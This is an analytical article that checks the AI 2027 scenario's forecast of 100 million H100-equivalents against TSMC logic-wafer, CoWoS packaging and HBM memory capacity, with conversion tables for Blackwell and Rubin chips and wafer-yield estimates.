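# Checking the AI 2027 compute forecast against foundry and memory capacity plans

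## What the AI 2027 compute forecast says and what an AI chip is made of

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 through 2027. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose systems automate first programming and then AI research, and finally surpass human experts altogether. The five authors released the scenario on 3 April 2025 with two alternative endings and said their goal was predictive accuracy. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

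The events in the scenario require a very large number of AI chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100s. (Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, and the H100 was its standard product in 2023 and 2024.) Romeo Dean, who wrote the forecast, is one of the scenario's five authors. He was then finishing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard and specialised in chip production, according to the *About Us* page of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario.

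A handful of factories make nearly all of these chips, and their owners discuss production capacity with investors. The forecast can therefore be compared with the owners' plans if both are in the same units.

Such a comparison would be of little use if the forecast simply followed from the scenario. Dean describes the sections on chip production and on who gets the chips as relatively informed and independent of the scenario. The later sections, on how a developer allocates its computing power, on automated research, and on costs, revenue and electricity, depend far more on the scenario's rapid AI progress. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a later scenario about Europe that builds on Dean's numbers, also treats those numbers as separable from the predictions about AI progress.

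That is mostly right, with two small exceptions. Dean raised the expected efficiency of chips made in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100, because in the story AI companies automate part of chip design. In the section on distribution, the leading company also designs its own chips in 2027 with help from its AI. The first change adds about 5 million H100-equivalents to forecast 2027 production, so someone who rejects the story entirely would forecast roughly 95 million.

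### The production table

For each year, Dean's model multiplies the area of AI chips that factories make by the chips' average performance per unit of area.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area made (million H100-sized units) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Efficiency multiplier (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Yearly production (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
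| Stock at year end (million H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

An H100-sized unit is the area of one H100 die, about 814 square millimetres of silicon. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a measure of performance. In 2027, 25 million H100-sized units times 2.4 H100e per unit gives 60 million H100e. The other columns use the same calculation, with some rounding. For example, 16 million times 1.64 is about 26 million, which Dean enters as 25 million.

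The stock is what remains in use at the end of the year. Dean assumes that about 2 million H100e existed before 2023 and that a chip stays useful for roughly four years, so the stock is slightly less than everything made so far. The rounded figures for 2027 don't show this difference, because 40 plus 60 is exactly 100, which leaves no room for retired chips.

Chip area grows by about 1.65 times a year from 2024 to 2027, which is Dean's estimate of how fast packaging and memory production can expand. Efficiency grows by about 1.35 times a year before the adjustment for automated design. Together they give growth of roughly 2.25 times a year. Factories would make 60 million H100e in 2027, compared with 43 million in the previous four years combined, so most of the stock in December 2027 would have been made that year. Whether the stock can reach 100 million H100e therefore depends mainly on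 what factories can deliver in 2026 and 2027.

Dean projects that the leading AI developer will use 15 to 20 million H100e by the end of 2027, or 15 to 20 percent of the world total, up from around 500,000 when the forecast appeared. He expects the developer to own only about 6 percent of the world total and to rent the rest of what it uses from cloud companies such as Microsoft.

The forecast has held up reasonably well so far. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that compute growth was mostly on pace, with a possible exception for the largest training run. They estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions as a whole was at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, and later raised that to about 75 percent using data up to July. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Dean, write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*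 that they now think AI that can replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027. However, Europe 2031 assumes somewhat slower growth in computing power than Dean did, mainly because the machines that print the finest circuits are scarce.

### What an H100-equivalent measures

Dean defines the H100e by total processing performance, or TPP, a measure the US government uses in its chip export controls. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A chip's value in H100e is its TPP divided by 15,800.

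Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. For the H100, it is 15,800 ÷ 814, or 19.4. Dean counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4, a threshold just below Nvidia's older A100. This excludes ordinary processors and small graphics cards.

The definition suits training AI models, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. It suits running finished models less well, because a model that produces text must keep reloading its data from memory, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Dean still accepts H100e as a strong proxy for running models, but uses a separate unit based on memory bandwidth to calculate how many AI researchers a company could run. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, counts as 2.5 H100s in arithmetic and 2.2 in bandwidth.

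To check the forecast against factory output, we have to know what each chip contains, because a total in H100e specifies only an amount of arithmetic. The number of chips and the amount of silicon can vary for the same total. One B200, for example, is a single product with two large dies, so it uses about twice as much silicon as an H100 but supplies 2.5 H100e. The amount of memory can also vary, since designers can attach more or less of it to the same processor.

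### How an accelerator is built

"AI chip" is a loose term for what engineers call an accelerator. The finished package is a flat module that holds several pieces of silicon from different factories. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging, after which other firms mount the packages on boards and install them in servers.

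The parts that compute are the logic dies. A foundry, meaning a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, prints many copies of a die on a disc of silicon 300 mm across, the logic wafer, and then cuts them apart. Some copies have defects and go to waste. Dean reckons on about 28 working H100-sized dies per wafer. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design the leading accelerators, and the foundry for nearly all of them is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* counts two TSMC process families as advanced logic: N5, the 5-nanometre family that Nvidia uses for Blackwell, and N3, the 3-nanometre family, which Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses. (Epoch AI is a research group that publishes data on AI hardware.)

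The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They make dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on their own wafers, then stack 8, 12 or 16 dies and connect them vertically. The resulting stack of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, moves data much faster than memory on a separate module could. An H100 has positions for six stacks around its die, but Nvidia enables only five in most versions. A B200 has eight stacks of eight dies each. It holds 192 gigabytes in total, or 24 gigabytes per stack and 3 gigabytes per die.

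TSMC then joins the logic dies and HBM stacks with a process called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). It places them side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer that contains only wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base that connects it to the circuit board. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into so small a space. Interposers are also made from wafers, so a headline about "wafers" for AI may refer to logic, DRAM or CoWoS wafers, which yield quite different numbers of finished chips.

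Each accelerator design has a fixed recipe, and no amount of one ingredient makes up for a lack of another. The number of packages that a year's supplies allow is

packages = the smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per package), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package) and (packages that CoWoS lines can assemble).

The B200 has two dies and eight memory stacks. In a hypothetical year, suppliers deliver 24 million good dies and 64 million stacks for a chip with this design, and TSMC can assemble 10 million packages. The dies would be enough for 12 million packages but the stacks for only 8 million, so Nvidia would get 8 million. A third of the dies would stay in storage, and a new logic plant would not increase output.

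Because parts can be stored, chip output in any one quarter can differ from what that quarter's supplies would allow. Epoch AI notes that some Blackwell chips unfinished at the end of September 2025 had already used logic wafers but no HBM or packaging. Over a year or two, the smallest of the three supplies still determines how many chips are finished.

According to Epoch AI, packaging was the scarcest part in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS lines, and memory became the bottleneck during 2025. Logic was less of a constraint because phones, computers and network equipment use the same wafers. The four big designers of AI chips took only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding other customers. They have hardly anyone to outbid for CoWoS and HBM. Epoch AI's estimates of their share of CoWoS in 2025 range from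 roughly 80–85 percent to over 90 percent, and in the second half of that year they took nearly all the HBM. To get more of either, they have to wait for new production lines.

### What companies disclose about capacity

Statements about these lines are either guidance, which is what a company tells investors, or reported capacity, which is what analysts and the supply-chain press say about the company. Reported capacity often has more precise numbers, but their origins are less certain. Either kind of statement is useful for checking a forecast only if it can be converted into a count of dies, stacks or packages.

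A figure in wafers per month is the most direct to convert into a number of chips. At Dean's 28 good dies per wafer, a plant that processes 10,000 N5 wafers a month makes 10,000 × 12 × 28, or about 3.4 million H100-sized dies a year, enough for 1.7 million packages with two dies each. Companies and analysts tend to quote the rate a plant will reach by December, and a common mistake is to apply that rate to the whole year. A line that climbs steadily from 60,000 to 100,000 wafers a month over a year produces about 960,000 wafers, compared with 1.2 million if it ran at the year-end rate throughout.

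Company guidance more often gives growth rates, and a forecast based on them depends on the accuracy of the starting figure. For packaging and memory, Dean relied on TSMC's plan to expand CoWoS capacity by 1.6 times a year through 2026 and SK Hynix's projection of 1.6 times growth in HBM demand. Dean used 1.65 for both and applied it to an estimate of the chip area produced in 2024. Over three years, using 1.65 instead of 1.6 changes the 2027 result by less than a tenth. An error in the 2024 estimate would change the 2027 result by the same proportion, and Dean gives no yearly totals of CoWoS wafers or HBM stacks to check the estimate against. SK Hynix's projection is also for demand, which can grow faster than production capacity.

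Revenue converts into units if one knows the price. Dean divided TSMC's 2023 revenue from N5 and N3 by the price of a wafer and got about 2.5 million wafers, room for some 70 million H100-sized dies. AI chips took about 2 million of these, or 3 percent. (The production table has 3 million for the same year, which would make it a little over 4 percent; either way the share was small.)

Dividing revenue by a unit price gives the wrong count when prices vary. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks worth about $1.4 billion to Chinese customers in December 2024, which implies $200 a stack. Newer and taller stacks cost more, so dividing a 2027 revenue forecast by $200 would give far too many stacks. A share of revenue is even harder to interpret. *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026) doesn't imply that AI chips use a third of TSMC's wafers, because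 customers pay very different prices for old and new processes, and TSMC also earns money from packaging.

Capital spending, the money a company puts into buildings and machines, is a poor guide to how many units it will make and when, because one budget may cover several products and plants that will not open for years. It does show intent, and sometimes how desperate customers are for supply. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines.

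Epoch AI describes all three HBM makers as effectively sold out and expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027. If buyers have already claimed everything a plant can make, its capacity is a fair estimate of its output, with no need to allow for idle machines. But we can't work out how large that capacity is from the fact that the plant is sold out.

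## Turning a stock of H100-equivalents into chips made each year

The forecast's 100 million H100e is a stock on one date, while a factory's capacity is measured per month or per year. The same stock can be built up at different rates. If chipmakers built it up evenly over four years, they would make 25 million H100e a year. Dean has them making 60 million in 2027 alone, which takes 2.4 times as much capacity for the same total. We therefore have to convert the stock into yearly production, and then into dies and packages, before we can compare it with factory capacity.

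### Production implied by the stock

The chips made in a year equal the rise in the stock plus whatever owners retired:

production = stock at year end − stock one year earlier + retirements

In Dean's table, the stock grows by 4.5 million H100e in 2024, 9.5 million in 2025, 22 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027, while production in those years is 5, 11, 25 and 60 million. The gaps of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 0 million look like retirements, but they don't quite fit Dean's assumption that a chip lasts about four years. If every chip lasted exactly four years, the stock at the end of 2026 would be everything made since the start of 2023, or 2 + 5 + 11 + 25 = 43 million, but the table has 40 million. By the end of 2027 the chips made in 2023 would be gone, and the stock would be 5 + 11 + 25 + 60 = 101 million, compared with 100 million in the table.

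The 2027 stock fits a four-year life almost exactly, but the 40 million for 2026 does not, apparently because of rounding. Subtracting one year's stock from the next while ignoring retirements would put required production in 2026 at only 22 million H100e, which is 12 percent too low. The production row, which lists 25 million for 2026 and 60 million for 2027, is the safer starting point.

The exact lifetime of a chip hardly matters. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data puts it at three to six years. A three-year life would lower the December 2027 stock to 96 million H100e, and a six-year life would raise it to at most 105 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator shipments, leaves out retirements because sales are growing so fast that the last two years make up most of the stock. In Dean's forecast, 85 million of the 100 million H100e date from 2026 and 2027.

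### The delay between factory and data centre

Timing makes a larger difference. A chip that a customer receives in December used factory capacity in the autumn. In its separate *Methodology* for chip components, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale of the accelerator, with a plausible range of 8 to 14 weeks. The package enters the CoWoS line and takes up its HBM about 8 weeks before the sale. These lead times do not include the time spent making the wafer.

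Dean's estimates start from chips shipped, so the stock is best read as chips delivered. To be delivered by 31 December 2027, a chip needs its logic wafer finished by about 22 October and its packaging started by about 5 November. The logic wafers for chips delivered in 2027 are therefore finished between late October 2026 and late October 2027. With chip area growing 1.65-fold a year, that period yields about 9 percent less silicon than calendar 2027. For packaging and memory, the difference is about 7 percent.

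Epoch AI counts a chip when it is ready to install, and notes that bringing it online takes additional time. If production grows steadily at the forecast's rate, about a third of the 60 million H100e made in 2027, or 20 million, would arrive in the last three months of the year. If installation takes three months, only about 80 million of the 100 million H100e delivered by the end of December would be running.

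Some chips use up wafers, packaging and memory but don't reach a customer for a long time, if ever. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia wrote off 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. The number of chips made in a year can therefore exceed both the number sold and the number added to the usable stock.

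### Two routes to physical units

The area route starts from Dean's silicon figures of 16 million H100-sized units in 2026 and 25 million in 2027, or about 13,000 and 20,000 square metres of working dies. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin packages each contain two large dies, so that is enough silicon for 8 million Blackwell packages in 2026 and 12.5 million Rubin packages in 2027.

The chip route starts from performance and divides it by what one package can do. Dean put the B200 at 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second and Rubin, which Nvidia had not yet specified in detail, at 6 quadrillion. With the H100 at about 1 quadrillion, the packages are worth 2.5 and 6 H100e:

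2026: 25 million H100e ÷ 2.5 = 10 million Blackwell-class packages

2027: 60 million H100e ÷ 6 = 10 million Rubin-class packages

These two numbers are the reference case. The number of packages doesn't grow between 2026 and 2027, so the whole increase in production, from 25 to 60 million H100e, comes from switching to a better chip. The 2027 figure is therefore very sensitive to how much better that chip is.

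Assigning each generation its own year is a fair simplification. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales when its fiscal quarter ended in July 2026, but had started shipping Rubin by that autumn. Most of what Nvidia sold in 2026 was therefore Blackwell. Some Blackwells will presumably still be made in 2027, which would raise the number of packages that year because each supplies fewer H100e than a Rubin.

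For 2026, the chip route gives more packages than the area route (10 million against 8 million), because Dean's average efficiency for that year is higher than Blackwell's. For 2027, it gives fewer (10 million against 12.5 million), because Dean expected Rubin to contain 2.4 times the silicon of an H100, which is about a fifth more than a B200 and also more than the Rubin that Nvidia actually built. Ten million packages of the size Dean expected would use as much silicon as 24 million H100s, close to the forecast's 25 million.

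Counts of Nvidia's accelerators, which it calls GPUs, are easy to misread because "GPU" can mean either a single die or a package of several. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies, and that there were 3 million packages. The number of dies per package can also change. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* mentions unconfirmed reports that Nvidia dropped a planned version of Rubin with four dies. If that version had replaced the standard one, the same silicon would have made half as many packages.

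### The chips behind the numbers

The table below compares Nvidia's chips with Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2. It has two columns for H100e because the value can depend on whether one counts 16-bit or 8-bit operations.

| Chip | H100e at 16 bits | H100e at 8 bits | Logic area | TSMC process | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1 | 814 mm² | N5 | 5 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | about 1,600 mm² | N5 | 8 |
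| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | about 1,600 mm² | N5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | about 1,600 mm² | N3 | 8 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | not published | N3 | 8 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | not published | N5 | 4 |

The B300 is an upgrade of the B200 that matters mainly because it has more memory, 288 gigabytes instead of 192. Both chips have the same number of memory stacks, but each stack in the B300 has 12 dies instead of 8. The figure of 2.5 H100e for both chips applies to the versions Nvidia sells in its large server racks. Epoch AI says these versions are rated 10 percent higher than the standalone ones and make up most sales. If every Blackwell were a standalone chip, the reference case for 2026 would need 11 million packages.

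Counting a TPU as a Blackwell-class package introduces little error. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which handles TPU production for Google, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined performance of 2 million H100e. That is about 2.5 H100e each, the same as a B200.

A count of packages alone can mislead when chip designs differ as much as Trainium2 and Blackwell do. About 1.5 Trainium2s equal one H100, and nearly four equal one B200. If Trainium2 supplied a tenth of the 25 million H100e in 2026, Amazon would need 3.75 million chips where 1 million Blackwells would do, and the total would rise from 10 million packages to almost 13 million. HBM demand would rise by a smaller proportion, because each Trainium2 package has less memory.

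### Is the efficiency multiplier too high for 2026?

Dean's efficiency multiplier for 2026 is 1.64, but a B200, with 2.5 H100e on about twice the area of an H100, reaches only 1.25. At that level, 25 million H100e would require

25 million ÷ 1.25 = 20 million H100-sized units

where the forecast has 16 million. The extra 4 million units are a quarter more silicon, or some 140,000 additional wafers at Dean's 28 good dies per wafer. Comparing the multipliers directly gives a gap of 31 percent, because 25 divided by 1.64 is 15.2 and Dean's table has 16. If the silicon stayed at 16 million units instead, factories would deliver 20 million H100e in 2026, and the following year would begin 5 million short.

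The mismatch comes from how Dean arrived at 1.64. He started from 0.9 in 2024 and continued a historical trend of 1.35 times a year, whereas real chips improve in steps when a new generation arrives. Blackwell was a small step per unit of area, since Nvidia got most of its gain by joining two dies. Dean's assumed Rubin was a large step, with 6 H100e on 2.4 times the area, which gives a multiplier of 2.5. A smooth line from the H100 to that Rubin starts and ends in about the right place but is too high in the years when Blackwell dominates.

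To raise the average to 1.64, Rubins in late 2026 would have to make up 31 percent of the whole year's silicon, if the rest were Blackwell and Rubin performed as Dean expects. With Nvidia's published 16-bit performance, they would have to make up about half. Neither share is plausible for a chip with no recorded sales by July. TPU v7 may perform better than Blackwell per unit of area because it uses the newer N3 process, but Google doesn't publish its die sizes.

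This is a flaw in the 2026 row, but it doesn't make the year's production impossible. Logic was the least scarce of the three inputs in 2025, and the reference case's count of Blackwell packages already accounts for the extra silicon, since ten million packages with two dies each contain 20 million dies.

### Rubin and the precision of its arithmetic

Dean expected Rubin to be about 2.4 times as fast as a B200. That came from dies 1.2 times as large, a gain of 1.7 from the move to N3, and 1.1 from other improvements. (Multiplied together these give 2.24, or 5.6 quadrillion operations per second, so the 6 quadrillion was already rounded up.)

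Nvidia now lists Rubin at 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 1.6 times the B200's rate but less than Dean estimated. Die size explains part of the shortfall. Nvidia describes Rubin's dies as limited by the reticle, the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and HWCooling puts them at around 800 square millimetres each. The B200's dies were already about that size, so there was no room for the 20 percent increase that Dean assumed. Without that increase, the estimate would be about 4.7 quadrillion.

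Most of Rubin's improvement is in less precise arithmetic. Computers can store a number in 16 bits, or less precisely in 8 or 4, which is often precise enough for neural networks. On earlier chips, halving the number of bits roughly doubled the speed, so TPP, which multiplies speed by bit length, was about the same at either precision. Rubin's TPP is higher at 8 bits than at 16, because Nvidia lists 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, 4.4 times the 16-bit figure. An H100 performs about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so a Rubin is worth 8.8 H100s in 8-bit work, compared with 4 in 16-bit work.

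| How Rubin is measured | H100e per package | Packages for 60 million H100e | H100-sized dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's 2025 estimate | 6 | 10 million | 20 million |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 4 | 15 million | 30 million |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 8.8 | 6.8 million | 14 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.3–6.1 | 10–11 million | 20–23 million |

The high-count case, the 15 million packages in the second row, needs 50 percent more packages than the reference case and 20 percent more silicon than Dean's 25 million units. The choice of measure has an equally large effect if we hold the silicon fixed. Dean's 25 million units use enough silicon for 12.5 million Rubins, which amount to 50 million H100e at 16 bits, a sixth below the forecast, or 110 million at 8 bits, nearly double the forecast.

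Nvidia's most prominent figure for Rubin, 50 quadrillion operations per second, is unsuitable for this conversion because it applies to 4-bit numbers and relies on sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero. Dividing that figure by the H100's 16-bit speed would make one Rubin worth 50 H100s, and 1.2 million Rubins would seem to satisfy the whole forecast for 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives 35 quadrillion for training, 3.5 times Blackwell's speed at the same precision.

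The right measure depends partly on the definition and partly on how developers use the chips. A strict reading of Dean's definition favours the 8-bit figure, because US export rules use the highest TPP when a chip has different values at different bit lengths. But Dean described Rubin's expected performance and budgeted training runs in 16-bit operations. Elsewhere in the forecast, Dean converted 16-bit operations to 8-bit ones by doubling them, which was reasonable in April 2025 but is wrong for Rubin.

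Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that 16-bit formats were late in their cycle and that 8-bit training could become standard by around 2028, which would make 2027 a year of transition. More recently, Epoch AI based its own H100e on 8-bit operations because it understood that major AI laboratories now use them widely for both training and running models. Dean also expected the leading developer to devote only 20 percent of its computing power to training runs by late 2027. Generating synthetic data, which takes a similar share, mostly involves running finished models, where low precision is common.

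Running models also depends on memory bandwidth. Nvidia lists Rubin's bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second in its rack specifications and up to 22 in its architecture description. Dean used 3.6 for the H100, so Rubin has 5.3 to 6.1 times as much. This happens to be close to Dean's original figure of 6, which is a reason to keep 10 million packages as the reference case even though Rubin fell well short of the 16-bit speed Dean expected.

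The 16-bit count is the most demanding, so if suppliers can deliver parts for 15 million Rubin-class packages in 2027, the forecast's production figure holds by every measure in the table. With parts for only 7 million, it holds only if 8-bit arithmetic is the standard. The 8-bit measure also reduces the problem with 2026, since Rubins would need to be only about an eighth of that year's silicon for the average to reach 1.64.

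### The boost from AI-designed chips

The rise in the 2027 multiplier from 2.2 to 2.4 comes mostly from chips specialised for running models. Dean kept the increase small, arguing that efficiency gains are getting harder to achieve and that companies would direct most of their automated research elsewhere.

Without the boost, 55 million H100e remain. That lowers the reference case from 10 million packages to 9.2 million, and the high-count case from 15 million to 13.75 million. The estimate from the area route doesn't change, because better designs get more performance from the same 25 million units of silicon.

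Even this small boost is doubtful for two reasons. First, a logic wafer has to be finished by late October 2027 to count in that year's deliveries, so a chip that AI systems designed in the middle of the year would have at most a few months of production. Second, by the forecast's own numbers, making more specialised chips would lower the average multiplier from 2.2. Dean describes a typical one for 2027 as having the silicon area of 60 H100s and the processing performance of 100, which gives a multiplier of about 1.7 (100 ÷ 60). Each also has the memory bandwidth of 200 H100s, but the production forecast doesn't count bandwidth.

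## Logic wafers: what the forecast needs and what TSMC can make

The reference case requires about 20 million large logic dies in 2026 and another 20 million in 2027. TSMC's capacity figures are in wafers, and the number of good dies on a wafer depends on how big the dies are and how many have defects.

### From packages to wafers

The conversion is

wafers = packages × dies per package ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

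Die yield is the share of dies that pass testing. Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after assembly. Packaging yield affects the number of logic wafers needed because the logic dies in a failed package are lost.

The number of dies per wafer is a matter of geometry. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* assumes that the outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer is unusable, which leaves a circle 294 mm across with an area of about 67,900 square millimetres. Dividing by 800 square millimetres gives 85 dies, but rectangles don't fit neatly along a round edge. A common approximation subtracts the ones that hang over:

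dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the usable diameter of the wafer and A is the area of a die. For the 800 square millimetre die, the formula gives 85 − 23, or 62 dies per wafer. Cutting the dies apart uses a little more space, so 60 is a reasonable round number. The same formula gives about 600 for a phone processor of 100 square millimetres, so a few million AI chips can use as much silicon as tens of millions of phone processors.

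Epoch AI puts die yields on advanced processes at 50 to 85 percent. Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. For packaging, Epoch AI uses 95 to 99 percent for the established version of CoWoS and somewhat less for the version that joins Blackwell's two dies. *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, cites a press report of 98 percent for the largest packages TSMC now mass-produces. The three sets of yields below span these figures, with 90 percent as a cautious lower value for packaging.

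| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Packaging yield | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Good dies per wafer after packaging | 27 | 40 | 50 |

Dean's figure of 28 good dies per wafer is close to the low column. If a wafer holds 60 dies, that figure implies that fewer than half of them work.

For the 2027 reference case at middle yields, the calculation is

10 million × 2 ÷ (60 × 0.70 × 0.95) = 20 million ÷ 39.9 = 0.50 million wafers

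| Case | Large dies needed | Wafers, low yields | Wafers, middle yields | Wafers, high yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, area route | 16 million | 0.59 million | 0.40 million | 0.32 million |
| 2026, reference case | 20 million | 0.74 million | 0.50 million | 0.40 million |
| 2027, reference case | 20 million | 0.74 million | 0.50 million | 0.40 million |
| 2027, area route | 25 million | 0.93 million | 0.63 million | 0.50 million |
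| 2027, high-count case | 30 million | 1.11 million | 0.75 million | 0.60 million |

The number of wafers needed depends more on yield than on the choice of case. Going from high to low yields nearly doubles it, while the high-count case needs only 1.5 times as many wafers as the reference case. Blackwell probably belongs towards the high-yield column, because TSMC has been making N5 wafers for years. Rubin is a new chip with very large dies on N3, so the middle or low column is safer for 2027.

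The 2027 reference case requires 42,000 wafers a month at middle yields. The most demanding combination, the high-count case at low yields, requires 93,000.

### How many wafers TSMC makes

TSMC publishes the share of its wafer revenue from each process, but not the number of wafers. Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue, as Dean did, using prices of $20,000 for an N3 wafer and $17,500 for an N5 wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, N3 brought in about $8 billion, which implies 400,000 wafers. For all of 2025, the method gives about 1.3 million N3 wafers and 2.2 million N5 wafers, up from 0.7 million and 1.5 million in 2024.

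The revenue figure in this estimate is well supported. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* puts TSMC's 2025 revenue from the two processes at about $62 billion, and Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $63.5 billion. The wafer price is less certain. Epoch AI's range for N3 is $17,000 to $22,000, which would put 2025 output between 1.2 and 1.5 million wafers.

Epoch AI checked its N3 estimates against those of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. SemiAnalysis's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to 1.19 million wafers, 7 percent fewer than Epoch AI's. The two would agree if the average N3 wafer had sold for about $21,600, and Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price may be too low in some quarters. The comparison covers only N3, so the larger N5 figure has less support.

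The same method also applies to the first three quarters of 2026. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives the revenue shares for the first quarter, its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives those for the second, and Zhang (张)'s *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the October call, gives those for the third. The wafer counts below assume that wafers still bring in 85 percent of TSMC's revenue, as they did in 2025, and that prices have not changed.

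| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $35.9 billion | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion |
| N2 share of wafer revenue | not listed | 3% | 8% |
| N3 share | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| N5 share | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| N3 wafers at $20,000 | 380,000 | 510,000 | 650,000 |
| N5 wafers at $17,500 | 630,000 | 640,000 | 630,000 |

The second-quarter figure for N3 works out at 170,000 wafers a month, within the range of 160,000 to 175,000 that TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) gave for N3 capacity in that quarter.

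The third-quarter figure of 217,000 wafers a month looks too high. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026), citing supply-chain sources, forecast capacity of only about 180,000 a month at the end of the year. Higher prices probably account for most of the gap. TechNode reported in June that N3 prices would rise by about 15 percent in the second half of 2026, and at $23,000 a wafer, the third-quarter revenue corresponds to only 190,000 wafers a month.

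With that correction, and assuming output of 180,000 wafers a month in the fourth quarter, TSMC would make about 2.0 million N3 wafers in 2026. TrendForce's capacity figures alone, which rise steadily from about 125,000 a month to 180,000, give 1.8 million. Either way, N3 output grew by roughly half in a year. N5 output would be about 2.5 million wafers if N5 prices haven't changed, and lower if they have also risen.

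The Blackwell packages in the 2026 reference case need 0.4 to 0.74 million wafers, or 16 to 30 percent of that N5 output.

### What TSMC plans for 2027

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches the planned amount. In April 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced an exception for N3 because of demand for AI chips. TSMC would open a new N3 plant in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, a second in Arizona in the second half, and a third in Japan in 2028. By October TSMC had brought the Arizona date forward slightly, to the third quarter of 2027. It had also added another Tainan plant, which is due to start production in the first half of 2028 (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*).

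These plants will add few of the wafers the forecast needs. Wei said in April that building a plant takes two to three years and bringing it to full output takes another one or two. By late October 2027, the cut-off for logic wafers in that year's deliveries, the Arizona plant will have barely started production, the first Tainan plant will still be far from full output, and the other two will not have opened.

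Converting existing lines is faster. According to Tom's Hardware, N3 shares 85 to 90 percent of its tools with N5, and TSMC makes much of both at one site in Tainan, where it has been converting N5 lines to N3. Each conversion reduces N5 output, but that matters less once Nvidia's main product has moved from Blackwell to Rubin.

TSMC hasn't said how many N3 wafers it expects to make in 2027. If it kept up the reported year-end rate of 180,000 a month, it would make 2.2 million. Its stated growth rate gives a higher estimate. At its 2026 technology symposium, TSMC said that combined N3 and N5 capacity was growing by 25 percent a year from 2022 through 2027. That is a five-year average, but applying it to Epoch AI's total for 2025 gives 4.3 million wafers in 2026 and 5.4 million in 2027. The 2026 figure is close to the 4.5 million estimated from revenue. If N5 stayed at 2.5 million in 2027,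 about 2.9 million wafers would be N3.

At middle yields, the 2027 reference case would take 17 to 23 percent of those 2.2 to 2.9 million N3 wafers. The high-count case at low yields would take 38 to 51 percent, which is physically possible but a large share for accelerators alone.

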